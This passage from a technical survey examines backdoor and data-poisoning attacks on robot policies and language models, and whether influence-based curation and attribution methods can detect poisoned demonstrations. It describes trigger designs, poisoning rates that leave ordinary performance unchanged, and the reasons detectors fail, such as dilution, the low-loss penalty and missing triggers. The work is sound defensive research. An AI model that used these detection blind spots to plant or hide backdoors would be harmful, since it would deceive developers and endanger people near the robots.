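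Suppose instead that the sticker and the wrong action appear only in the poisoned demonstration's first step, and its second step is normal. The effects no longer cancel. The poisoned demonstration now changes the action without the sticker by 0.255 per unit of weight, about 26 times as much as a clean one. But the policy moves 0.995 without the sticker, and extra weight on the poisoned demonstration brings this closer to the correct value of 1. A curation method that keeps the demonstrations that most improve ordinary behaviour would therefore rate the poisoned one as the best in the dataset. A measurable effect on ordinary behaviour is not enough to detect the poison, because that effect can look helpful.

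*Quality over Quantity* (QoQ) is a partial exception to the first premise because it rescales every gradient to length one before comparing it with the trusted set. In the original example, every clean step then matches the trusted steps perfectly and scores 1. The poisoned steps score 0.707 and −0.707, which average to 0, so QoQ would rank the poisoned demonstration last. With rescaling, the large gradient in $q$ lowers the poisoned demonstration's score, even though no trusted demonstration contains the sticker.

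This is encouraging, but the example makes QoQ look better than it would on a real policy with millions of parameters, where clean steps do not match one another perfectly. QoQ could also give a low score to rare but useful behaviour, because that behaviour produces gradients that the trusted set lacks.

### Short misbehaviour in a long recording

Even a score that reacts strongly to the poisoned steps can lose them when it averages over a whole demonstration. Suppose a demonstration has 200 steps, of which 20 are poisoned. A step score gives those 20 the worst possible value, 0, and gives each of the other 180 steps 0.8. The average is

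$$\frac{20\times 0+180\times 0.8}{200}=0.72$$

A typical clean demonstration would average 0.8, so the poisoned one's average of 0.72 is lower, but perhaps not low enough to stand out. If the averages of clean demonstrations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 5.5% of them will be below 0.72. In a dataset with 320 clean demonstrations, about 18 would look more suspicious than the poisoned one, even though the step score had identified every poisoned step.

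QoQ, DemInf and Demo-SCORE all average step scores over a demonstration, and CUPID averages or sums them. DataMIL can score segments of 15 steps instead. If the 20 poisoned steps were consecutive, at least ten would fall in the same segment, and that segment would average 0.27 or less. Scoring segments would solve the dilution problem, but not the problem that the query lacks the trigger.

Scoring shorter segments also brings back the noise that averaging was meant to remove. Hejna and colleagues found that skilled demonstrations scored lowest around the grasp, so a rule that flagged the lowest-scoring segment of each recording might mostly flag the moment the gripper closes.

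In Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, the wrong behaviour fills the entire recording, so averaging over the recording doesn't dilute it. These episodes would escape an influence score only if they had little effect on ordinary operation.

### How poisoned policies behave without the trigger

The clearest evidence comes from the driving game. Kalra and colleagues trained ten policies per condition, and without the trigger, the poisoned policies' average reward was only about two points below the unpoisoned policies' 841. The standard error of each average was between 1.3 and 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

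In a separate test, scores from normal races did not reveal how badly the same kind of policy would do when an attacker timed the trigger. The policy averaged 833 points in normal races and 795 when the trigger appeared at random moments, but about −4,700 when the attacker chose the moments.

Kalra and colleagues also found that some triggers slightly raised the reward in ordinary driving. They suggest that a consistent visual cue made the policy accelerate more decisively. A score based on ordinary reward would then make the poisoned data look useful, as in the second version of the sticker example.

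The evidence from Bühler and Schutera's real robot is noisier. They ran each policy only 30 times without the trigger word, so their success rates of about 50% each have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and they could have missed a moderate drop. Their comparison of the policies' predictions with the recorded movements in 80 held-out clean episodes provides stronger evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less error, all three policies scored about 0.94.

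On this second measure, the policy trained with one poisoned episode still scored 0.94 when Bühler and Schutera added the trigger word to the instructions, even though its success rate on the robot was only 6.7%. Its movements went in roughly the right direction but were too imprecise to complete the task. A method that relies on held-out loss, such as DataMIL, might therefore have missed this backdoor even if its query had included the trigger.

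The poison caused only part of the drop. When the instruction contained the trigger word, even the unpoisoned policy succeeded in only 27.8% of rollouts, apparently because the wording was unfamiliar. The fair measure of one poisoned episode's effect is therefore the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%.

If a score cannot distinguish the poisoned episodes from clean ones, curation removes them only by chance. Deleting half of the 323 episodes would then remove all three poisoned ones about one time in eight.

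Larger policies have been tested in more detail in simulation, where rollouts are cheap. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for four VLAs in the LIBERO simulator. Their aim was to make the robot carry out an entire different task when the trigger was in view. They compared their attack with earlier ones, including one called GoBA. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the results were:

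| Model | Ordinary success, no poison | Ordinary success, new attack | Attacker's task, new attack | Ordinary success, GoBA | Attacker's task, GoBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 7.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 17.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 89.8% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 89.4% | 13.9% |

The new attack lowered success on ordinary tasks by an average of 3.8 percentage points. In the group of tasks where the attack worked most often, π0.5 carried out the attacker's task in 86.8% of triggered rollouts and still succeeded at 95.6% of its ordinary tasks, a success rate that would lead few developers to suspect a backdoor.

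These results do not show what a dishonest contributor to a shared dataset could achieve. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who also controls how the victim's policy is trained, and much of the attack's strength depends on that control. GoBA, which used ordinary training on mixed data, rarely got the robot to complete the attacker's task. It was still dangerous because the robot failed its instructed task in 73% to 94% of triggered rollouts, depending on the model. But it also reduced ordinary performance more. The figures for unpoisoned policies come from earlier publications whose test procedures may differ, so the size of these losses is uncertain.

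Huang and colleagues then tested their attack on a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. The poisoned policy succeeded in 48 of 80 ordinary rollouts, compared with 50 of 80 for a clean policy. In 80 rollouts with the trigger in view, it completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed the instructed task 72 times.

A difference of two rollouts could be chance, but if it were real, it would be large enough to matter for an influence score. A loss of 2.5 percentage points spread over eight poisoned demonstrations is about 0.3 points each, probably several times the effect of a typical clean demonstration in a set of 800. The third premise requires the poison's effect on ordinary success to be small compared with that of a clean demonstration, and a small drop in the overall success rate does not show whether it is.

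Their gradient measurements also cast some doubt on the premise. When they trained a policy on clean and poisoned demonstrations together, the gradients from the two sources conflicted in 68% of comparisons. The average cosine between them was −0.103, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means no relation. In the sticker example, a poisoned demonstration affected $p$ just as a clean one did. Here, learning the backdoor tended to work slightly against learning the ordinary tasks, which could lower the poisoned demonstrations' scores even on a query without the trigger.

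It is unclear how useful this would be for detection. Clean demonstrations of different tasks can also conflict with each other, and a detector would have to distinguish the signal from those conflicts. Huang and colleagues also measured the gradients during training, whereas CUPID uses the finished policy and corrects for curvature. Under Huang and colleagues' own training procedure, the average cosine rose to +0.091, so the signal may depend on how the victim's policy was trained.

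Other experiments on VLAs show a similar but less complete split between ordinary and triggered behaviour. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 4% of the demonstrations for three VLAs. When the trigger combined an object and a phrase, the policies carried out the attacker's chosen sequence in 48% to 75% of triggered rollouts and still succeeded at 61% to 88% of their ordinary tasks. On a real arm, the corresponding figures were 50% and 60%.

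### Poison that enters after the recording

Harmful data can also enter the training set through a world model, which predicts what a robot would see after an action and can therefore generate extra training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings that look safe and would produce a safe policy if a developer trained on them directly. They cause harm only when a world model uses them as a starting point.

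The full attack was tested on a simulated navigation task, in which an agent learned by reinforcement learning inside a world model. The attack altered 5% of the starting states. Without the trigger, the resulting policies did as well as unpoisoned ones across five training runs, but when the trigger was present, they kept choosing the attacker's action and ran into a corner.

No choice of query solves this curation problem, because scores for the original recordings estimate their effect on a policy trained on those recordings, but the victim's policy learned from generated data. A developer would have to score the generated data and then trace each harmful piece back to its original recording.

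The threat to robots trained by imitation is still speculative. When Rathbun and colleagues attacked a world model that generates demonstration videos, the videos often showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere, and the researchers concluded that the data was too poor to train a vision-language-action model (VLA). The attack never produced the dangerous behaviour for six of nine objects when the camera position was familiar and the instruction was specific.

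### When ordinary operation exposes the poison

The argument does not apply to poisons that damage ordinary performance. The early releases in Bedi's simulations are an extreme case, because they have no trigger and the robot dropped the object in nearly every rollout when they made up 80% of the data. Kalra and colleagues also saw performance fail in the driving game, where the reward collapsed only after they had poisoned 70% to 80% of the frames in which the car accelerated, or roughly a third of the whole dataset.

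A small share of poisoned demonstrations can also have an obvious effect. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GoBA poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on long tasks was 58.2%, compared with a published 94.5% for the clean model. A developer would notice a gap of that size, and CUPID would have many failed rollouts to trace, though it might still attribute them to the wrong demonstrations.

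The argument also fails if the trigger appears during evaluation. CUPID found the causes of failure in TuckBox and Bookshelf because those failures occurred in the rollouts it used for scoring. A trigger could appear in the rollouts by accident, especially if it is an everyday object, such as the blue cup Huang and colleagues used on a real robot or the eggplant used in *TMT*'s real-robot tests.

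If such an object appears in one in a hundred ordinary rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 22% in 25 rollouts, the number that Agia and colleagues used on real robots, and 63% in 100 rollouts. In the sticker example, even if only 1% of the observations in the query contained the sticker, the poisoned demonstration's average effect on the action would still be about 0.24, or 12 times that of a clean demonstration. But an invented word or an unusual pattern may never appear in ordinary rollouts.

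### The nearest thing to a direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a robot curation method on demonstrations that contain a trigger. The closest is *IF-CPS*, in which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on small simulated controllers. They trained each controller by behaviour cloning on 100 expert demonstrations, with between 5% and 20% of the data made faulty, and measured how well influence scores ranked the faulty demonstrations. The six tasks included balancing a pole, flying a quadrotor in a figure eight, and controlling the temperature of a building and a chemical reactor.

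Their method, IF-CPS, keeps the influence formula and changes the query. In the notation used earlier, the score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi)=-\Big(\sum_{t}\omega_t\,\nabla Q_t(\theta)\Big)^{\top}C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_\xi(\theta)$$

where $Q_t$ is the quantity of interest at step $t$ of a test run and $\omega_t$ is the weight of that step. Standard influence uses the prediction error at every step, with equal weights. IF-CPS combines three alternatives:

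- **Safety influence** replaces the prediction error with a smooth measure of how far the system comes to breaking a limit, such as a maximum temperature.
- **Trajectory influence** keeps the prediction error but gives early steps more weight, because early mistakes affect everything that follows.
- **Propagated influence** also multiplies each weight by how much the system amplifies a small disturbance up to that step. It needs a mathematical model of the machine.

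The combined score rescales each of these to between 0 and 1 and takes the average.

Standard influence did no better than guessing. Its AUROC averaged 0.47 over the 24 combinations of task and poisoning rate and was below 0.5 in 11 of them. IF-CPS averaged 0.71. With 10% faulty data, IF-CPS reached 1.00 on a pendulum task, compared with 0.63 for standard influence, and 0.92 on the building task, compared with 0.50. Safety influence alone reached 0.93 on the pendulum task. These differences support the first premise, since the methods used the same data and inverse Hessian and differed only in the query.

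The results are too unstable to rely on, because each is an average of only three training runs. For the quadrotor with 20% faulty data, IF-CPS had an average AUROC of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what two perfect rankings and one completely reversed ranking would give. Li and colleagues also report that, on the same task, the 30 demonstrations removed as most suspect included all 20 faulty ones, which is impossible with a reversed ranking. On the other five tasks, the 30 removed included between 12 and 16 of the 20 faulty demonstrations, compared with about six if the 30 were chosen at random.

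The faulty demonstrations had no trigger, and their effects showed in normal operation. With 20% faulty data, the quadrotor quickly left its course and the reactor overshot towards its temperature limit. The experiment therefore tests the easier case, in which the harmful behavior appears in the query. It also uses small networks that take no camera input or instructions.

Among the studies of triggered backdoors, Kalra and colleagues name detection as future work, and Bühler and Schutera say the same of dataset auditing. Huang and colleagues tried further training on clean data and filtering the camera images, but did not screen the demonstrations. Nobody has yet reported where CUPID, QoQ or DataMIL would rank a poisoned episode like the three that disabled Bühler and Schutera's robot.

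## Tracing an observed misbehaviour back to its training data

In *TMT*, a real robot arm told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was in view. Developers with a recording of such misbehaviour can try to identify the demonstrations that taught it. The recording contains the trigger, so the behaviour they score includes the backdoor's effect. Scores based on ordinary operation can miss a poisoned demonstration mainly because that effect is absent. Even when the trigger is present, many attribution methods miss poisoned training examples, at least in language models and image classifiers, where researchers have run the best experiments.

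### From average success to a single event

CUPID averages over many rollouts and weights each one by its success or failure. To explain a single event, developers can keep CUPID's action influences $\psi$ and drop the rest. If $W$ is the set of steps in which the robot misbehaved, the score of a demonstration $\xi$ with $H$ steps is

$$\Psi_{\text{event}}(\xi)=\frac{1}{|W|\,H}\sum_{(s',a')\in W}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

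A high score means that more weight on the demonstration would make the robot's wrong actions more likely.

The ranking should start with the demonstrations whose removal would stop the misbehaviour. Clean demonstrations of picking up a knife may also rank highly, because the robot learned the motion from them. Some demonstrations will rank highest even if none caused the misbehaviour and the robot grabbed the knife only because it had never seen an eggplant. To test whether the top-ranked demonstrations are responsible, one can remove them, retrain the policy and stage the same scene again.

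Nobody appears to have published this test for a robot with a backdoor.

### Six gradient methods near chance

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. In 5% of the pairs, the prompt contained a trigger and the response contained an insult. The trained models misbehaved on more than 99% of triggered prompts. For each misbehaviour, Li and colleagues ranked the training examples with six earlier gradient-based methods and their own method, representation gradient tracing (RepT).

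They also set an easier task, in which the 250 bad examples were openly harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed into 4,750 ordinary examples. The table gives the average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve), averaged over the three models. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.05, the share of bad examples.

| Method | Openly harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
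|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DataInf | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoGra | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| RapidIn | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TracIn | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| LESS | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Although every query in the backdoor test contained the trigger, the earlier methods did little better than guessing. LESS did best among them, on the Qwen2.5 model, where about a quarter of its top ten examples were poisoned. A reviewer might have spotted the pattern from those two or three examples, but would have found few of the other poisoned examples by reading further down the list.

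One of the two reasons Li and colleagues give is that the size of a gradient depends heavily on the length of the response. An example's gradient is an average over all its words, so short responses tend to have larger gradients, and a plain dot product favours them regardless of content. LESS and the normalised version of TracIn largely correct for this. Both did far better than plain TracIn on the harmful examples, but the correction hardly helped on the backdoor examples.

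The other reason is that the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. A backdoored example is an ordinary instruction with a small addition to the prompt and an insult in the response, so most of its gradient comes from the ordinary content. A harmful request, by contrast, differs from a cooking question in almost every word. This explanation fits the pattern in the table better, though Li and colleagues did not test it separately.

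### What RepT compares instead

RepT leaves the model's parameters out of the comparison. It uses the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes at one of its layers for each word. For every training example and every query, it joins two of these lists into a signature:

$$h(z)=\big[\,H(z)_{\text{last}},\;g_H(z)_{\text{first}}\,\big]$$

RepT's signature has two parts. $H(z)_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last word of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. $g_H(z)_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first word of the response, and indicates how the hidden state would have to change to produce that response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between two signatures. RepT normally uses the layer where hidden states change most from the previous layer. Using both parts worked better than either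 alone, and averaging over all the words made the results worse.

It is also fast. On the harmful examples, RepT took 0.37 hours with Llama 2 7B, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

The perfect backdoor score needs some caution because all the poisoned examples shared a trigger and an insult, and no clean example contained the trigger. A method that only matches similar prompts could do very well under those conditions, and so could a text search by someone who had guessed the trigger. A robot's trigger may be an object in a camera image, which is harder to search for, so a good similarity score would still be useful. But the test does not show whether RepT can distinguish a poisoned example from a clean one that contains the same trigger.

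### Is the normalised TracIn the same as QoQ?

If normalised TracIn used the same formula as *Quality over Quantity* (QoQ), its poor result would be bad news for QoQ. The two are close but not identical. QoQ divides each gradient $g$ by its length, so the product of two gradients is their cosine similarity. The TracIn variant applies layer normalisation, which in its standard form subtracts the mean $\bar g$ of the gradient's $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation. The product of two such gradients is

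$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(g_j-\bar g)}{\text{sd}(g)}\cdot\frac{(g'_j-\bar g')}{\text{sd}(g')}=d\,\cdot\,\text{corr}(g,g')$$

The factor $d$ is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking, and a correlation is a cosine similarity computed after subtracting the means. When the vectors have many thousands of entries that average close to zero, the two formulas should therefore rank the examples almost identically. The rankings could differ more if the variant normalises each layer separately, but Li and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

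The methods differ much more in what they compare. The TracIn variant uses one gradient for a whole response. QoQ uses one for each step, finds the best match among the steps in the query, and only then averages, so the ordinary parts of a query should mask the unusual part less. The language-model result is therefore a reason for caution about rescaled gradients in general, but it doesn't test QoQ directly.

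### Leaving out the training error

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ask how much less certain a model would be about a query if somebody withheld certain training examples. Their InfoLoss score is the increase in the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the model's output at the query $x_*$:

$$\mathcal{I}(S;x_*)=\mathcal{H}[f_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}\setminus S]-\mathcal{H}[f_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}]$$

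$S$ is the withheld set, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $f_*$ is the output. An ordinary network gives a single output without a measure of its uncertainty, so Tailor and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies one. The approximation treats two inputs as related if changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs for both in similar ways. For a single training example $x$, the score becomes

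$$\mathcal{I}(x;x_*)=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{v_{x,*}^2}{v_*\,(\sigma^2-v_x)}\right)$$

Here $v_{x,*}$ is the covariance between the outputs for the training example and the query, $v_x$ and $v_*$ are their variances, and $\sigma^2$ is an assumed noise level. The formula includes neither the example's label nor the model's error on it. In an ordinary influence score, by contrast, the gradient is the error multiplied by the sensitivity of the output, so an example the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero.

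They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They added a trigger to 1% of the images, 50 from each class, and mislabelled them. The attack worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean images did not change. For each of 100 triggered test images, the task was to find the 50 responsible training images. The table gives the share of the 50 that each method placed among its top 50, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top image is always one of the 50 and 0.5 if the highest-ranked of the 50 is always second.

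| Method | Share found in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100% | 1.00 |
| Similarity of internal features | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| Influence functions | 5.8% | 0.50 |
| Gradient dot product | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.9% | 0.19 |
| Random | 1.1% | 0.05 |

When Tailor and colleagues tested TRAK, the method behind CUPID's calculations, it found no more poisoned images than random selection did. They ran it on a single model, as CUPID does, which may have made it less accurate.

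Influence functions do better in the second column. They missed 94% of the poisoned images but often ranked one at or near the top. Finding one is enough for a developer who can recognise a suspicious example on sight to start an investigation, but it is no use for automatic removal.

Similarity of internal features did almost as well as InfoLoss, so the Bayesian theory explains little of the success on this task. The task was also easier than searching the whole dataset. Tailor and colleagues restricted the candidates to one class in a related experiment and kept the same set-up here. The 1.1% for random selection is consistent with this, since it is about what 50 guesses among 5,000 images would give.

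### Attribution without gradients

A developer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service may have no access to its gradients. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, get around this by training many slightly different copies of the model and recording the loss of every example under each. If the losses on a training example and on the query tend to rise and fall together, the two probably depend on the same things in the model. The score is the covariance of the two losses across $K$ copies:

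$$\mathcal{I}(x_i,x_j)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L_i(\theta^k)-\bar L_i\big)\big(L_j(\theta^k)-\bar L_j\big)$$

$L_i(\theta^k)$ is the loss on example $i$ under copy $k$, and $\bar L_i$ is its average over the copies. Pan and colleagues show that this covariance is approximately the usual influence formula if the copies stay close to the original model. In practice they use the correlation, which corresponds to rescaling the gradients to equal length and worked slightly better in their tests.

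Pan and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. Of 5,000 training questions, 500 contained a trigger word and had a refusal as the answer. With 50 copies of each model, the top-ranked examples for triggered queries consistently included poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues show examples but report no recall or precision. A few examples are weak evidence, because 10% of the data was poisoned and three random examples would include at least one poisoned one 27% of the time. For robots, the method would avoid the difficulty of computing gradients for a large VLA, but 50 extra rounds of fine-tuning could take more compute than the gradients.

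### Three choices behind every influence score

Many of the same researchers who developed RepT returned to the subject in September 2026. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that attribution methods often disagree because they answer different questions. An influence score depends on the behaviour $B$ that somebody measures, the intervention $\mathcal{P}$ on the training example (removing it, say, or giving it more weight), and the training process $\mathcal{T}$ that turns the intervention into a new model. For a query $q$ and training example $k$, the influence is

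$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\big]$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the original model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ is the model that the intervention and training process would produce.

To separate these choices from errors of approximation, Li and colleagues used a simple image classifier for which they could compute the effects almost exactly. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking by the effect on the query's logit (the model's raw score for an answer) instead of its loss gave a τ of only 0.41 between the two rankings. Ranking by the effect of full re-optimisation instead of a single training step, which is the difference between a classical influence function and a gradient dot product, gave 0.04. In both cases, the rankings differed because they measured different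 effects.

The choice of which behaviour to measure matters especially when only part of the output is wrong. In one test, Li and colleagues corrupted either the final answer or the explanation in some science questions. Measuring the answer found the corrupted answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, but measuring the explanation instead reduced this to 0.11 to 0.13. Measuring the explanation worked better for finding corrupted explanations.

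### The conditional backdoor

Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment is harder than the one for RepT because the trigger alone does not identify a poisoned example. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, the trigger appeared in a particular context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same trigger in a different context and the right answer, and the remaining 4,000 were clean. The trained model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions in the activating context, and answered about 94% of questions correctly when the trigger or the context was missing.

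They then combined four attribution methods with four measures of behaviour. The answer margin is the logit of the chosen answer minus that of its strongest competitor, and GradSim is a gradient dot product on the finished model. The table gives average precision, for which chance is about 0.10:

| Method | Loss, whole response | Loss, explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
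| GradSim | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Getting a good result required using TracIn and applying it to the answer logit rather than the whole response. TracIn differs from GradSim mainly in that it sums gradient products over several training checkpoints. Its results for the whole response also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.03 for the answer logit.

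Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained the model. When they ranked examples using TracIn and the answer logit, the removed set contained 84.3% of the poisoned examples and almost none of the harmless ones with the trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the poisoned examples. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. Removing the top 500 by answer margin worked equally well, although that set contained only 74.7% of the poisoned examples. With GradSim and the answer logit, the removed set contained 22.3% of them, and the retrained model still gave the attacker's answer 79.5% of the time.

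Similarity of internal representations was much less reliable here than on the CIFAR-10 task, which it had nearly solved. Its average precision was 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and it selected the harmless trigger examples about twice as often as random selection did, a mistake that the RepT test could not reveal. Li and colleagues did not include RepT in the comparison.

They also varied the query, still using TracIn with the answer logit. Average precision was 0.87 when the question contained the trigger and the measured answer was the attacker's. Without the trigger, it fell to 0.31 for the attacker's answer and 0.17 for the correct one. With the trigger and the correct answer, it was 0.06, which is below chance because the poisoned examples make the correct answer less likely and so tend to rank low.

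The results carried over to Gemma 2 9B, where TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.86. They carried over less well to Llama 3.1 8B, where the same method scored 0.46 and representation similarity scored 0.63. The backdoor was also weaker in Llama, working only 49% of the time. In a separate test on mislabelled images, measuring the logit instead of the loss improved TracIn but made classical influence functions worse, so the better measure depends on the method.

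### Why a large effect can get a small score

In the earlier example of a robot that overshoots a cup when a sticker is in view, the poisoned demonstration scored more than a thousand times higher than a clean one on a triggered query. TRAK and influence functions approximate the same formula, yet they failed on triggered queries in most of these tests. Two changes to the example show how they can fail.

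First, lower the ridge penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001, so that the policy fits the poisoned demonstration almost perfectly, as large networks often do. Second, replace one of the 49 clean demonstrations with a clumsy one in which there is no sticker but the arm moves twice as far as it should, to both sides. The best parameters are now $p=1.020$ and $q=0.995$. With the cup on the right and the sticker in view, removing a demonstration changes the arm's movement as follows:

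| Demonstration removed | Estimate from the influence formula | True change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A clean one | +0.0004 | +0.0004 |
| The clumsy one | −0.0196 | −0.0200 |
| The poisoned one | −0.0046 | −0.995 |

Removing the poisoned demonstration has about 50 times the effect of removing the clumsy one, but the influence formula ranks the clumsy one first, even with an exact inverse Hessian and the trigger in the query. The formula calculates the effect of giving a demonstration slightly more weight. The policy already reproduces the poisoned actions, so extra weight changes almost nothing, but removing the demonstration leaves no other to determine $q$. The denominator that TRAK leaves out would correct for this.

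*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this problem the low-loss penalty and describes it as common to all gradient-based influence estimators. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained an image classifier on 10,000 ordinary examples and 150 handwritten digits from another dataset, then looked for the training examples that explained its predictions for new digits. Existing estimators consistently failed to rank the 150 digits as influential. Rescaling the gradients to remove the effect of the loss raised average precision by a factor of up to 25.

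Each of the successful methods avoids the penalty. TracIn uses checkpoints from before the model had fitted the poison, when the poison's gradients were still large. InfoLoss leaves out the error. In the sticker example, the covariance with the triggered query is about 50 times as large for a poisoned step as for a clumsy one, which is close to the ratio of their true effects. But rescaling was not enough for LESS or the normalised TracIn, probably because their queries covered whole responses and most of each response was normal.

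Redundancy also makes tracing harder. When 500 examples teach the same backdoor, the exact leave-one-out influence of each one is small, even though together they cause the entire problem.

### What a robot query would need

A robot policy has no answer logit, because its actions are continuous movements. The obvious substitute is the log-probability of the action the robot took, but this works badly for a single event. Take a policy that outputs an average movement $\mu_\theta(s')$ in one direction and adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient is

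$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')=\frac{a'-\mu_\theta(s')}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla\mu_\theta(s')$$

If the robot took exactly the average action, the gradient is zero and the query provides no information. Otherwise, the gradient's sign depends on whether noise moved the arm slightly more or less than average, which has nothing to do with the knife. CUPID can average out this noise over many rollouts, but a single event provides much less data to average. It would make more sense to measure the movement itself, such as how far the hand travels towards the knife at that step.

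For diffusion policies and similar models, it is unclear even what should substitute for the log-probability. *Quality over Quantity* uses its VLA's training loss, which bounds the log-probability, while CUPID replaces the training loss with a different quantity. Nobody has compared the options on a triggered query.

Developers don't need to know the correct action to trace a misbehaviour, because they can build the query from the action the robot took, which is in the recording. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the model's own prediction in place of the true label, and the Qwen3 experiment worked best when the query contained the attacker's answer.

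Comparing the misbehaviour with normal behaviour would still help, and the developers can often do this by staging the scene again without the eggplant. The query is then the difference between the two movements. In the sticker example this difference is just $q$, so the clean and clumsy demonstrations both score zero and the poisoned one ranks first. On a real policy the other demonstrations would not score exactly zero, but the ordinary parts of the movement should largely cancel. If removing an object doesn't change the robot's behaviour, the developers can put it back and remove another.

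The same comparison helps to choose the steps in $W$. A rollout may have 450 steps, and most of them do not cause the failure. The steps that matter are those before the gripper reaches the knife, where the arm turns away from the carrot. Once the gripper is above the knife, any clean demonstration of picking up a knife would teach the policy to close the gripper, so a query from that moment would lead to the wrong demonstrations. The query needs trimming first even if only the best match is used, as in QoQ, because the best match for many clean demonstrations would be an ordinary reaching movement in the failed rollout.

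Training demonstrations also need to be examined in segments, since the poisoned action may fill only a small part of a recording. RepT can also score single words, and in one example it identified the false word in a training sentence that had taught the model a factual error. A version for robots could mark the suspicious seconds of a demonstration for a reviewer to watch.

A convincing test on a robot would include clean demonstrations in which the eggplant is on the table and the robot correctly picks up the carrot, like the harmless trigger examples in the Qwen3 experiment. Without them, a method could score perfectly by flagging every recording that shows an eggplant. The developers would also need to save checkpoints during training, which CUPID and QoQ do not use.

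The recall that was enough for Qwen3 might not be enough for a robot. After Li and colleagues removed 84% of the poisoned examples, the backdoor was gone even though about 78 remained. A single poisoned episode was enough to disable Bühler and Schutera's robot arm, so a method that found two of their three poisoned episodes could leave the backdoor working.

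## Searching for poisoned demonstrations when the trigger is unknown

Tracing a misbehaviour back to its training data requires a recording of the misbehaviour, and a developer who has just downloaded a shared dataset has none. The policy passes its tests, nobody has seen a trigger, and the dataset may contain no poison at all. The developer can only look for demonstrations that differ from the rest in some way that a poisoned one probably would. Researchers have tried several such differences:

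| Approach | What makes an item suspicious | What the developer needs besides the training data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | The model's fit to it depends mostly on the item itself | Nothing | Mislabelled images |
| Influence on clean data | It strongly affects ordinary behaviour | Clean validation examples | Text summarisers |
| Representation outliers | The model represents it unlike other items | Nothing | Image–caption models |
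| Verified examples | It resembles a known poison | A few confirmed poisons and clean examples | Image classifiers |
| Functional attribution | Trusted examples do not account for the model's output | Trusted examples | Image classifiers, language models |
| Run-time monitoring | It puts the policy in an abnormal internal state | Clean rollouts | VLAs in simulation and on a real arm |

Functional attribution and run-time monitoring examine the inputs to a trained model, so they do not identify which demonstrations to remove. Only the run-time monitoring work used robots.

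### Self-influence

The self-influence of a training example is its estimated effect on the model's own loss on that example. For a demonstration $\xi$, it is

$$\text{SI}(\xi)=\nabla\ell_\xi(\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_\xi(\theta)$$

A demonstration's self-influence is given by the influence formula with the demonstration as its own query and without the minus sign. A high score means that extra weight on the demonstration would greatly reduce the policy's error on it. The calculation needs no rollouts, trusted demonstrations or guess about the trigger.

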